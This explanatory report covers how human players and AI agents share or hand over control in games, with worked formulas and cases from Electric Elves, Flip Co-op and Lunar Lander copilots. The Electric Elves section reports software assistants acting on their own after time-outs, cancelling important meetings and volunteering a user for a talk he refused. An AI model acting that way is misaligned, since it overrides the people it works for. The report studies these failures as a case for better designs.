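# Sharing and handing over control between human players and AI agents in games

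## What it means to share control of a game with an AI agent

In many games, a person and an AI agent can both make decisions for the same side. The agent may control some of a character's actions while the person controls the rest, play a few turns and then hand back control, or run a teammate who takes orders. Some of these arrangements let people with disabilities play games whose controllers they can't fully operate. Others help beginners keep up or give solo players a partner. In all of them, someone has to settle who decides what and whether that can change during the game.

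The video game Rocket League can illustrate several ways of sharing control with an AI agent. Players drive cars to play football, and they have to steer, accelerate, brake, jump and boost, often in quick succession. A player with little strength in her right hand might steer and accelerate while a program presses jump for her when the ball is in the air. A computer player might drive the second car on her team and follow her orders to guard the goal or attack. If her hands tire halfway through the match, she could press a button to have the program drive her whole car until she presses it again.

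While she steers and the program jumps, the two are in *shared control*, meaning both act on one car through the same set of inputs. When she presses the button to rest, the right to decide passes from her to the program, which is a *handover*. She has *supervisory control* of the second car. She never touches its controls, but sets it a goal, watches, and gives a new order if things go wrong. Giving it the goal, along with any limits on how to pursue it, is *delegation*. *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that divides one car's controls. It calls the player who receives help the pilot and the helper the copilot, and uses the term partial automation when the copilot is software.

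The distinction between sharing and handing over control goes back to the automation researchers Sheridan and Verplank. They wrote in 1978 that a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on it at different times. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out that both can happen at once in the same vehicle. For example, a driver may share the steering with a system that nudges the wheel while cruise control has taken over the speed. The terms therefore describe how a particular input is controlled at a particular moment, and both can apply within a single match of a game.

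De Winter and colleagues also want to reserve the term "shared control" for a task that either party could do alone and that both are doing together. A player who only steers and a program that only jumps would not be sharing control by that standard. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, use a looser definition, in which a human and an AI control the same system through a common interface, directly and in real time. This definition fits games better, because they classify four of the eight games in their survey as giving the software tasks that the player never performs.

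### Agents, bots and policies

An *agent* is a program that takes in the state of a game and chooses actions. A *bot* is an agent that plays a character or a side, like the computer opponent in a practice match. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. Programmers can write this rule by hand or have a computer learn it.

*Reinforcement learning* is one way for a program to learn a policy. The program plays an enormous number of games, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy so that the choices that led to reward become more likely. OpenAI Five, a team of agents that competed with professional players of the battle game Dota 2, learned this way. A *language model* learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which is enough for it to hold a conversation and turn a spoken request into a command.

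Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, show how a language model can act in a game. In their virtual-reality puzzle, one program transcribes the player's speech and the game engine supplies the positions of the objects as text. GPT-4 receives both and returns a spoken reply and an action, such as pushing a particular stone, which another program checks and carries out. Each order took one to three seconds to process, which is fast enough for pushing stones but far too slow for hitting a ball in mid-air. A designer who wanted both in one match might have a language model handle the orders and a faster policy control movement.

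### From fixed lists to variable autonomy

Early thinking about people and machines assumed a fixed division of labour. *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues, 2012) traces this assumption to Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human-factors research, and a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what humans do better and what machines do better. In *fixed function allocation*, an engineer uses such a list to assign each job permanently to the better performer. In a game, the engineer might assign jumping to the program because software can time a jump precisely.

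Whether the player or the program does a job better can change as the player warms up, tires, or meets an opponent the program predicts poorly. Researchers responded with schemes for moving jobs between person and machine during the work, which those who built software agents and robots called *adjustable autonomy*.

Bradshaw and colleagues think that even this was too simple. They argue that help from a machine changes the task, as when a five-year-old helps with the dishes and the adult stops washing and starts monitoring the child. The task also changes for a player whose copilot controls the jump. She no longer has to time it, but she has to guess when it will come and have the car pointing the right way. They criticize "levels of autonomy" because designers assign tasks according to how well the machine performs alone, when much depends on whether the partners can predict and direct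 each other. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, reaches the compatible conclusion that more autonomy for the machine helps in some cases and harms in others, depending on how the partners share control and how smoothly responsibility shifts.

*Variable autonomy* means that the share of decisions an agent makes for itself can change during a task. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) describe a range from complete human operation to full autonomy, for the whole system or for parts of it. They classify such systems by which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, how, why and when. For games, the main questions are what passes between player and agent, who may start the change, when it may happen, and how the game combines their inputs.

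The control that passes between a player and an agent can be as small as one button or, in a turn-based game, a single move. It can also cover a subtask with a beginning and an end, such as fetching ammunition for a teammate, or a whole character, as when the player rests her hands. The more control passes, the more the receiver has to know. A copilot that only jumps can work with just the positions and speeds of the ball and the cars, but whoever takes over a whole car in the middle of an attack also needs to know what the attack was meant to achieve.

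Some systems fix the split of control before play, while others allow it to change between turns or at any instant. De Winter and colleagues list triggers for such changes in driving that carry over easily to games: a button press, an emergency, a new phase of the task, or bodily signs that the driver is distracted. A copilot that only controls jumping for the whole match falls outside variable autonomy in the strict sense, because its share of control never changes. However, *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that can both move about and handle objects, counts such "autonomy-sharing" systems as variable autonomy alongside "autonomy-changing" ones.

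*Arbitration* is the rule that turns two sets of inputs into the one command the game receives. Let *h* be the player's steering and *a* the agent's, each running from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). A blending rule sends the game

*u* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wa*

where the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent's input counts. With *w* = ½ this is a plain average, and the car turns fully only if both partners push fully the same way. Another rule adds the inputs and caps the total at the limit of the stick, so that either partner can turn fully alone. Mascetti and colleagues describe the Xbox mode that pairs two people's controllers as working by addition: if one steers fully left and the other fully right, the car goes straight. With a goalpost dead ahead, left and right are both good answers and straight on is the bad one. A selection rule avoids this by sending either *h* or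 *a* and never a mixture, at the price that one partner's input has no effect for a while.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, observe that systems often rely on blending or on switching rules without theoretical guarantees. They instead use game theory to derive a rule for takeovers. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study of a remotely driven telepresence robot, reported similar outcomes for shared control and for a button that let the operator take over from the autonomous system. The robot was meant to travel at one metre per second, so the two methods may differ more in a fast game.

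### Who may start a change

In a *human-initiated* system, only the person can change how control is split; in an *agent-initiated* system, only the software can; and in a *mixed-initiative* system, either can. Human-initiated systems are also called "adaptable", and agent-initiated systems "adaptive".

Both human-initiated and agent-initiated systems have drawbacks. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a paper on people who direct groups of robots, repeats a standard criticism of human-initiated systems, that deciding when to switch takes effort. A player who wants a rest has to notice that she is tired and find a moment to press the button while driving. An agent-initiated system spares her that, but its designer has to choose when the software steps in and how it hands the task back to someone who may have lost track of the ball. Outside games, the early office-agent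 system Electric Elves faced this problem in working out when to hand a decision to a person.

Mixed initiative can lead the player and the program to compete for control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, had operators drive a robot that could also navigate by itself. In a simulated arena, when both the operator and a program could change the mode, navigation and performance on a mentally demanding side task improved, and workload fell. With a physical robot, the researchers encountered what they call conflict for control between the operator and the switching program. In the match, the player could take back control, only for the program to detect poor play and take over again. If she then pressed the button again, the repeated switching could leave no one defending.

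### Four dimensions of shared control

Cimolino and Graham surveyed 55 shared-control systems from games, driving, creative work, mobility aids, remote robots and surgery. They looked for the differences that mattered most to users and arrived at four dimensions.

*AI role* describes who does what and when. In a supportive role, the agent helps with some of the player's tasks while the player stays mainly in charge. In Gekku Aim, a racing game for children with cerebral palsy, the agent lines up a shot with the nearest opponent when the player's aim is close. In a delegated role, the player can hand tasks to the agent, as in Mario Kart 8 Deluxe, which can accelerate the kart automatically. In a cooptable role, the player can take tasks over from the agent. In a clone of the arcade game Missile Command, for example, the agent aims until the player takes over the aiming. In a reciprocal role,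 tasks can move in both directions. In a complementary role, the agent has tasks that the player never performs. In Alienated, a version of Space Invaders for people who can press only one button, the agent shoots and the player uses the button to reverse direction.

*Supervision* describes whether one partner corrects the other. In Mario Kart, the agent supervises by steering the kart back when it is about to leave the track. In the Missile Command clone, the player supervises. Nobody supervises in Alienated, since neither partner can undo what the other does. Supervision can also be mutual. For example, some cars correct a drifting driver, who can overpower the correction by pushing harder on the wheel.

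*Influence* describes whether the partners respond to each other's commands. In Alienated they are independent, because the agent fires according to the state of the game, whatever the player presses. Influence is "interpreted" when the agent reacts to the player, as in one racing game where the assistance switches on only when it detects steering. It is "guided" when the player reacts to the agent, and "codependent" when both happen. One codependent example in the survey is a digital airbrush whose trigger pushes back against the user's finger over areas that already have paint.

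Cimolino and Graham call arbitration *mediation*, and it can be either combined or selected. Combined mediation includes blending, as well as cases like Alienated where the commands never conflict.

| Game | AI role | Supervision | Influence | Mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated; Zac - O Esquilo; a pair of exercise games | Complementary | None | Independent | Combined |
| Imaginary Pong for One | Complementary | None | Guided | Combined |
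| Mario Kart 8 Deluxe | Delegated | By the agent | Independent | Combined |
| Gekku Aim | Supportive | By the agent | Interpreted | Selected |
| Racing game with steering-dependent help | Supportive | By the agent | Interpreted | Combined |
| Missile Command clone | Cooptable | By the player | Independent | Selected |

No game in the survey is reciprocal, mutual or codependent. With so few games, this is weak evidence about what is possible. Hardware may explain part of it, because an ordinary gamepad can't push back against a player's thumb as a motorised steering wheel can against a driver's hands. Mascetti and colleagues do find a reciprocal arrangement in the copilot modes of commercial consoles, where two people each hold a controller and either can use every input. They also argue that the scheme omits the simplest split, in which each action belongs to exactly one partner. That seems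 too strict, since Cimolino and Graham classify Alienated as complementary, but the formal definition of the complementary role builds on that of the supportive role, which suggests some overlap.

Independent influence can confuse players about who controls what. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied ten people who don't normally play games as they tried two partly automated ones, and found them confused about what they controlled and what the software controlled. Cimolino's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation* (2023), reports that players sometimes mistook the copilot's actions for their own. *Collaboration confusion* is a convenient name for such mistaken beliefs, including those about why a partner acted.

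Cimolino and Graham designed the four dimensions for one human and one agent at a shared interface. The dimensions describe the steering and jumping in the opening match well, but they are of little use for describing the second car, whose controls the player never touches.

### Why play differs from driving or surgery

Of the six fields in the survey, Cimolino and Graham identify driving as the only one where it is preferable for the AI to do all the work. A passenger who arrives safely loses nothing by not driving. In surgery, the surgeon keeps authority because of their expertise, and the robot mostly steadies or guides their hand. In both fields, people can judge a way of sharing control by its result. But winning is only part of the point of a game, and an agent that wins for the player may take away the reason to play.

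Zhang and colleagues asked 24 participants to push coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Each participant played four versions: alone, giving orders to an AI companion, agreeing a plan with it first, and watching it do everything. Workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was highest when playing alone, at 7.23, and lowest when watching, at 3.69. But watching also had the lowest experience rating, at 2.61, compared with 5.47 for playing alone, 5.89 for agreeing a plan and 6.16 for giving orders. One participant called the watching version "more like an experience or guidance than a game." Eleven participants preferred agreeing a plan, ten preferred giving orders, three preferred playing alone and none preferred watching.

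The automatic version took away conversation as well as activity, so the study doesn't show how much each loss contributed, and a short puzzle with five circles is very different from a game that people play for months. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute. *Exploring automation in digital tabletop board game*, which studied groups playing the cooperative board game Pandemic with varying degrees of automation, found a milder version of the same problem. Automating the game itself had advantages, but it could also reduce enjoyment, flexibility and the players' awareness of what was going on.

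Players accept automation for some tasks. The participant who said that the automatic version was hardly a game also wanted an AI to take over the repetitive daily chores in the role-playing game Genshin Impact, which had drained the player's enthusiasm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a task feels like a welcome challenge or unwanted toil depends on the content. It probably depends on the player too, since three of their participants were happiest with no help.

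## Electric Elves: when an agent should hand a decision to a person

Electric Elves was a system of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for its daily office work in 2000. Like a computer-controlled squadmate in a game, each assistant had to decide whether to ask a person, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if none came. Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for a presentation, order lunch and track the user's location, and it exchanged messages with everyone else's Friday. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version went wrong and what replaced it.

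Friday most often had to decide whether the user would make it to a meeting on time. Users generally had better information about this than Friday, but constant questions would have annoyed them, and their answers could be slow. On average, users replied after five minutes at their workstations and after an hour on a handheld Palm computer.

### How the rigid rule failed

Friday initially learned what to do from its user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used these answers to build two *decision trees*, which are branching series of questions that lead to a conclusion. Friday used one tree to choose an action and the other to determine whether to take that action alone or ask the user.

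When the verdict was to ask, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up at the meeting room and wasted their time there, because the user hadn't replied and Friday had no rule for going on without her. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if five minutes passed without a reply. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes:

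- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose something.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give, again after a time-out.

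Earlier researchers had proposed various rules for when an agent should hand over a decision: when the person's choice has the higher expected value, when the agent is very uncertain, or when a mistake could do serious harm. These are all one-shot rules, in which the agent either decides or asks and doesn't revisit that choice. They work tolerably well for one person who answers promptly. In a team, other people's plans depend on the decision, so an unanswered question keeps everyone waiting.

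The five-minute limit ended the waiting, but it returned the decision to an agent that had asked because it was a poor judge of the matter. The limit also took no account of what was at stake. Five minutes may be long enough to wait before moving a chat between two colleagues but far too short before cancelling on the director. The 50 delays had a different cause: Friday was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay caused little trouble by itself, but Friday never looked ahead to the total nuisance, and a single long delay would have been much better.

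### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the one-shot rule with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of who gets to make the decision and for how long. The sequence can also include changes to the team's arrangements that give more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The strategy ends as soon as whoever currently has control makes the decision.

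A strategy can be written as a string of letters. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. D stands for an action that gains time, so HDA means that the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and eventually decides. Friday's two failed rules for asking were H and H(5)A. Neither is always bad, but it was a mistake to use the same one for every meeting.

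To compare strategies, the researchers calculate the *expected utility* of each, meaning its average result over all the moments at which an answer might arrive. For a strategy of asking a person and taking the decision back at time *T*, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of the person answering at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by time *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, allowing for possible mistakes. *W*(*t*) is the team's total loss from waiting until *t*. The first term covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide. An action that gains time adds a fixed loss but counts *W* from an earlier time, so further waiting adds less loss for a while.

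To apply the formula to an invented game example, suppose a squadmate reaches a fork and can either pick a route or ask the player. Its own choice is worth 6 points on average, and the player's is worth 10. The player answers at a constant rate of 0.2 per second, so the average wait is five seconds. Waiting *t* seconds in the open subtracts 0.05*t*² points.

If the squadmate decides at once, the result is 6. If it asks and waits without limit, it always gets the player's 10 points in the end, but the average waiting cost is 2.5, which leaves 7.5. To find the best moment for taking the decision back, compare what one more instant of waiting gains and costs. The chance of an answer is 0.2 per second, and an answer improves the decision by 10 − 6 = 4 points, so waiting gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points per second. The cost rises at 0.1*t* points per second, which is the derivative of 0.05*t*². The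 two are equal when

0.2 × 4 = 0.1*t*

so *t* = 8 seconds. Before that, waiting gains more than it costs, and afterwards it costs more than it gains. With this limit the formula gives about 8.0 points, and the player answers in time in about 80% of cases.

The best time limit depends heavily on the situation. Under fire, waiting might lose ten times as many points, 0.5*t*², and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.8 seconds, so the squadmate should hardly ask at all. If the loss grows steadily, at 0.3 points per second, waiting always gains more than it loses and the squadmate should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has asked should keep waiting when the person is equally likely to answer at any moment and the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate. A time limit makes sense only if the loss accelerates or the person becomes less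 likely to answer as time passes.

The squadmate could also delay the decision. Suppose that after eight seconds without an answer it can take cover, which loses 0.5 points and resets the waiting clock to zero. It then faces the original problem again, worth 8.0 points, so taking cover is worth 7.5, compared with 6 for deciding on the spot. The player stays silent that long in only a fifth of cases, so the average result rises from 8.0 to about 8.3. But the same reasoning applies after every further eight seconds, so with a fixed penalty the squadmate would hide for as long as the player stayed silent. This is the same fault that led to the 50 delays. The penalty for delaying has to rise with each repetition, as it does with real colleagues and real enemies.

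### How Friday chose its strategies

Scerri and colleagues selected strategies in the office using a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards and penalties. For a meeting, a situation included the user's location, the time left before the meeting, and whether the user had replied. The model divided time so finely that each meeting had 2,800 possible situations.

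A standard procedure, *value iteration*, then found the best action for each situation. It starts with rough values for all the situations and repeatedly updates each one using the values of the situations that can follow, until the values settle. After that, Friday only had to look up what to do. It might ask the user, wait for a reply, and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if she was still away, but an infinite penalty ruled out a fourth postponement.

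The researchers also computed the expected utility of some simple strategies, using estimates of how fast users answer and how much their absence costs:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide alone | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
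| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The values in the third column are worse than any real meeting could be because they assume that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so only their order means much. The rest of the table is more informative. When the user is in the office, asking first and then deciding is worth nearly three times as much as deciding alone for a small meeting, and about twice as much for a large one. When the user is away, asking first adds nothing for a large meeting. The full planner's choices largely agreed with this simpler calculation, although it often postponed the meeting before asking anyone. This agreement is some reassurance that the computation is right, but both methods rest on the same assumptions about users.

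Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. After the new planner replaced the decision trees, none of the four catastrophic mistakes happened again. Most of the remaining errors were questions asked a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

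This is good evidence that the system was usable, but weaker evidence that the planned sequences themselves helped. The new version introduced multi-step plans, explicit penalties for mistakes and a cap on postponements at the same time. The researchers, who were also among its users, didn't test it against a simpler rule with the same penalties.

The Fridays did not need the planner for the auctions they held to choose who would present at research meetings, because conditions hardly varied from one auction to the next. A three-line program asked the team leader, waited and then decided, and it closed the bidding at roughly the same time as the planner had. To see how often longer strategies are useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did almost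 no harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there.

### Takeover as a cooperative game

Electric Elves dealt with single decisions and had minutes or days to make them. Flip Co-op, Banik and Hovakimyan's 2025 framework, deals with continuous control, such as driving, where either the human or the agent is in charge at each moment. It models takeover as a mathematical game. At every step, both players choose whether to stay idle or act to change who is in control, and both try to minimize the same total cost. That total includes the cost of driving under whoever is in charge, plus *h* each time the human acts to change control and *a* each time the agent does.

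The human has more authority than the agent. If the human is in charge, control passes only when both act, which is worthwhile if it saves at least *h* + *a*. If the agent is in charge, the human is certain to take over when both act, but succeeds only with probability *p* when acting alone. A lone attempt costs *h* and saves *pd* on average, where *d* is the future cost that human control would save, so it is worthwhile when *d* is at least *h*/*p*. If *h* = 1, for example, *d* must be at least 2 when *p* is 0.5 and at least 10 when *p* is 0.1.

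These rules form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, though they might both do better by changing together. Suppose human control would save 5, with *h* = 1, *a* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.1. A lone attempt by the human costs 1 and saves only 0.5 on average, while a lone offer from the agent costs 0.1 and achieves nothing. Under the published thresholds, both stay idle and the agent keeps control, even though acting together would cost 1.1 and save 5. Banik and Hovakimyan note that the idle equilibrium may not be the best one. The example gives game designers a reason to make offers of control low-cost and noticeable, since an offer that the player accepts removes the uncertainty.

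The framework depends heavily on *p*, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the human's intent probability. Their main results assume that *p* is known, though they acknowledge that nobody can measure it directly and that it may change with time and circumstances. They suspect that it reflects a mismatch between the human's and the agent's goals, and would be 1 if those goals were identical. They therefore offer a second version that sets *p* to 1 and gives the two players separate costs. In this version, they find a single function that tracks both players' incentives, but such a function exists only if the players agree on how much better it is for one of them to be in charge.

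Two later papers by the same two researchers give *p* different meanings. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) treats it as how likely the human is to use the override, and proposes estimating it from the interventions the system observes. In the companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, given interface delays and the system's design. In a game, a low *p* could therefore mean that the player seldom presses the takeover button, perhaps because they are tired or content, or that the button often fails because of a bug.

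No person took or gave up control in the tests of Flip Co-op. Banik and Hovakimyan computed the strategies for a simple numerical system over 30 steps and for a simulated vehicle on a path with one bend. For the vehicle, they assumed that *p* rose from 0.1 to 0.8 towards the bend and fell again after it. They left experiments on robots for later. In the 2026 work on authority switching, the method performed better than permanent human or permanent automatic control at keeping a quadrotor drone at the right altitude, but fitting *p* to real operators remained future work.

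### Proposing an action instead of handing it over

Both approaches transfer the whole decision from one party to the other. Scerri and colleagues suggested that an agent might instead transfer only part of a decision, or act and let the user reverse it. An agent can also find an action and leave the person to approve it. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) presents a decision model of this case, in which the agent proposes an action and the human's evaluation determines what happens. If the agent is only advising, the human carries out an accepted proposal. If it is asking for authorization, the agent carries out the action once the human agrees, and a refusal hands control to the human.

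Their example has three bridges. A short-sighted human choosing alone takes a safe bridge worth 16.6 points, and a robot choosing alone takes another worth about 120. The robot can also advise the human to take a third bridge, which is worth 132 if the human accepts. If the human refuses, the result falls back to 16.6. Advising therefore beats full autonomy only if the chance of acceptance is above about 90%. With an attentive human who accepts 95% of the time it yields 126, but with a distracted one who accepts 20% of the time it yields only 40. (The 132 counts later rewards almost fully, while the 16.6 discounts them steeply. Counting both in the same far-sighted way barely moves the threshold.)

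Attention can also change which proposal is best. In a small simulated grid with the same three bridges, the best advice next to the most rewarding bridge was to cross it when the human's attention was high and to move away when it was low. The human in this simulation was a formula, so the percentages aren't evidence about real players, but the mechanism is still useful for thinking about the squadmate at the fork. "I'm going left unless you stop me" takes less effort to answer than "Which way?", and the player's silence is less of a problem because the squadmate has already said what it will do. But a distracted player may fail to stop a bad proposal. The bridge example leaves out this risk because inattention there only makes the human more likely to refuse.

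### Where a game would get the numbers

The response rate is the easiest number to obtain, because a game can record every question and the time until the player answers. The game would need separate rates for different situations, as Electric Elves had for the office and the Palm computer, because a player in a firefight answers differently from one who is looking at the map. The constant rate in the worked example is also doubtful. Nobody answers in the first few tenths of a second, and a player who has been silent for eight seconds may not have heard the question, which would make further waiting worth less than the formula gives. If the squadmate always takes the decision back after eight seconds, the records will never contain the answers that would have come later, so the designer would have to let some questions run longer.

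Misjudging the player's answer rate does less harm with a time limit than without one. If the player in the example really answers at half the assumed rate, waiting without limit yields 0 points instead of 7.5. Taking the decision back after eight seconds still yields 6.3, compared with 6.7 for the correct limit of four seconds. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that small changes to their costs hardly affected Friday's behaviour near the values they used, though it was much more sensitive to such changes at other values.

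The penalty for waiting is harder to estimate, but a designer could replay saved positions with the squadmate standing still for different lengths of time and measure how much the chance of winning falls. *Shared Autonomy*, a short description of a demonstration by Banik and Hovakimyan, proposes learning such penalties from interaction data with neural networks, and reports preliminary results in which learned switching did better than leaving one side in charge. The example also assigns no penalty to asking the question, whereas Electric Elves penalized interruptions, and penalized a message to a phone more than a box on the user's screen. At the fork, asking gains only 2 points over deciding at once, so a player who minds the interruption more than that would be better off if the squadmate just picked a route.

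The main difficulty is setting the values of the decisions. Replays can show which route wins more often, but that may not measure what the choice is worth to the player. Electric Elves assumed that a user who answered was right, which is sensible for questions about her own plans. In a game, a player may want to try her own tactics even when they are worse than the squadmate's. If the designer measures quality only by winning, then under the formula a strong enough squadmate should never ask her anything, and she loses the decisions she enjoys making. Choosing the 10 and the 6 is therefore partly a judgement about what the game is for. Games that let players choose when to switch avoid some of this guesswork.

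Scerri and colleagues modelled a single decision, and warned that a user handed many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. In a squad, four agents that each wait eight seconds for the same player can't all assume a reply rate of 0.2. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about using these strategies for modern AI agents, whose models would have to allow for uncertainty about whether a person is available.

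Electric Elves also let users correct the numbers without knowing them, by forbidding particular actions or situations. Some told their agents never to move a meeting to lunchtime, or never to act alone when the user was in the office at meeting time. The planner then found the best strategy within those limits. A player could similarly tell a squadmate always to ask before using the last medical kit. These rules can't replace the planner, however. When the researchers combined ten rules from all the users, the combined set excluded 1,180 of 2,760 situations but still left Friday with a choice of actions in most of the others.

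## Lunar Lander: correcting a player's inputs as they are made

In Lunar Lander, the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags, using a main engine underneath and a thruster on each side. Atari developed the original in 1979, and researchers now use a two-dimensional version from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The game runs at 50 frames a second, and an attempt lasts at most 20 seconds. A copilot therefore has a fiftieth of a second to pass on the player's input or change it, which is too short to ask the player a question and wait for an answer the way Electric Elves did.

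McMahan, Peng and colleagues found in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) that Lunar Lander players without help landed at the goal in 14% of attempts and crashed in 86%. One reason is that the controls are indirect. To turn left, the player has to fire the right thruster harder than the left one, which Sun, Ji and colleagues describe as counterintuitive in *FlashBack* (2025).

Another reason may be that players misunderstand the physics. People tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, so a player might stop thrusting above the flags and expect the ship to stop there. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play the game and estimated from their inputs how they thought the ship moved. These estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. A copilot could then work out where a player expected an input to take the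 ship, and choose the input that would take it there.

In most of these experiments, the flags move between attempts and only the player can see them. The copilot flies better than the player, but it has to infer the destination from the player's inputs. This restriction is artificial, since a game's software knows where the flags are. The hidden destination stands in for things the software can't know, such as which of two routes the player wants to take.

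### Blending the two inputs

The simplest way to correct an input is the blending rule described earlier, a weighted average of the player's input and the agent's, where α is the agent's weight. Suppose the ship is falling fast, and the player runs the main engine at 20% while the agent would run it at 80%. With α = 0.5 the engine runs at 50%, and with α = 0.75 it runs at 65%. If the ship needs more thrust, both are better than the player's 20%.

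Blending can fail here as it did in front of the goalpost. Suppose the ship is falling towards a pointed rock with flat ground on either side. The player steers left at −0.6, and the agent, which can't see the flags, steers right at +0.6. With α = 0.5, the result is 0, and the ship drops straight onto the rock. With α = 0.8, the result is +0.36, and the ship may clear the rock, but on the side the player didn't want.

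Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces this fault to blending's assumption that each partner has only one plan. The agent chooses its best route before it considers the player's input, so it never considers a second route that would suit them both. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when blending two safe inputs will cause a collision.

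### Choosing a good action close to the player's

The copilot in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates the value of every available action, meaning the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now. It discards the actions that are much worse than the best one, then executes the remaining action most similar to the player's, rather than an average.

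The *tolerance* sets how much worse than the best action an action can be and still pass. Reddy and colleagues call it α, but this report uses τ because a higher value means less help, the reverse of the blending weight. The copilot first subtracts the value of the worst action from every action's value. An action then passes if its adjusted value is at least (1 − τ) times that of the best action. With τ = 0 only the best action passes, and with τ = 1 every action does, so the player's input always goes through.

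The game has six actions, since the player can steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off. Four of them are enough for an invented example. The ship is falling fast and the player steers left with the main engine off:

| Action | Estimated value | Value above the worst | Controls that match the player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine only | −20 | 80 | 0 of 2 |
| Main engine and steer left | −30 | 70 | 1 of 2 |
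| Steer left only (the player's input) | −80 | 20 | 2 of 2 |
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

With τ = 0.6, an action needs at least 0.4 × 80 = 32 points to pass. The player's input has 20, so the copilot discards it. Two actions pass, and the copilot picks the one closer to the player's input, which keeps the left steering and adds the main engine. With τ = 0 it would fire the main engine alone, and with τ = 0.75 or higher it would leave the player's input unchanged. The subtraction matters because values are often negative. Without it, the threshold at τ = 0.5 would be half the best value of −20, which is −10, and even the best action would fall below it.

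At the pointed rock, left and right both have high values and straight on has a low one, so the copilot accepts the player's choice of left. This depends on good value estimates, which the copilot learns by reinforcement learning. It receives penalties for speed and tilt throughout, then a large reward for landing at the flags or a large penalty for crashing. The copilot also observes the player's input, so it can learn that steady steering to the left usually means the flags are on the left.

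Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot on 12 people with an average age of 24. Each had 20 practice attempts, then 30 alone and 30 with the copilot, in an order that varied between players. The researchers set τ to 0.6, but lowered it to 0 when the player pressed nothing, which gave the copilot full control. They therefore added a key for players who wanted to do nothing. They also strengthened the ship's legs, because the standard game was too difficult for people.

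Every player landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot. Across the group, both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (*F*(1, 11) = 165 for landings and 260 for crashes, both with *p* < 0.0001). The player and copilot together also landed more often than the copilot alone, which could not see the flags, but they crashed more often. The players found the copilot good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent. They also thought it steadied the ship so much that it slowed the descent.

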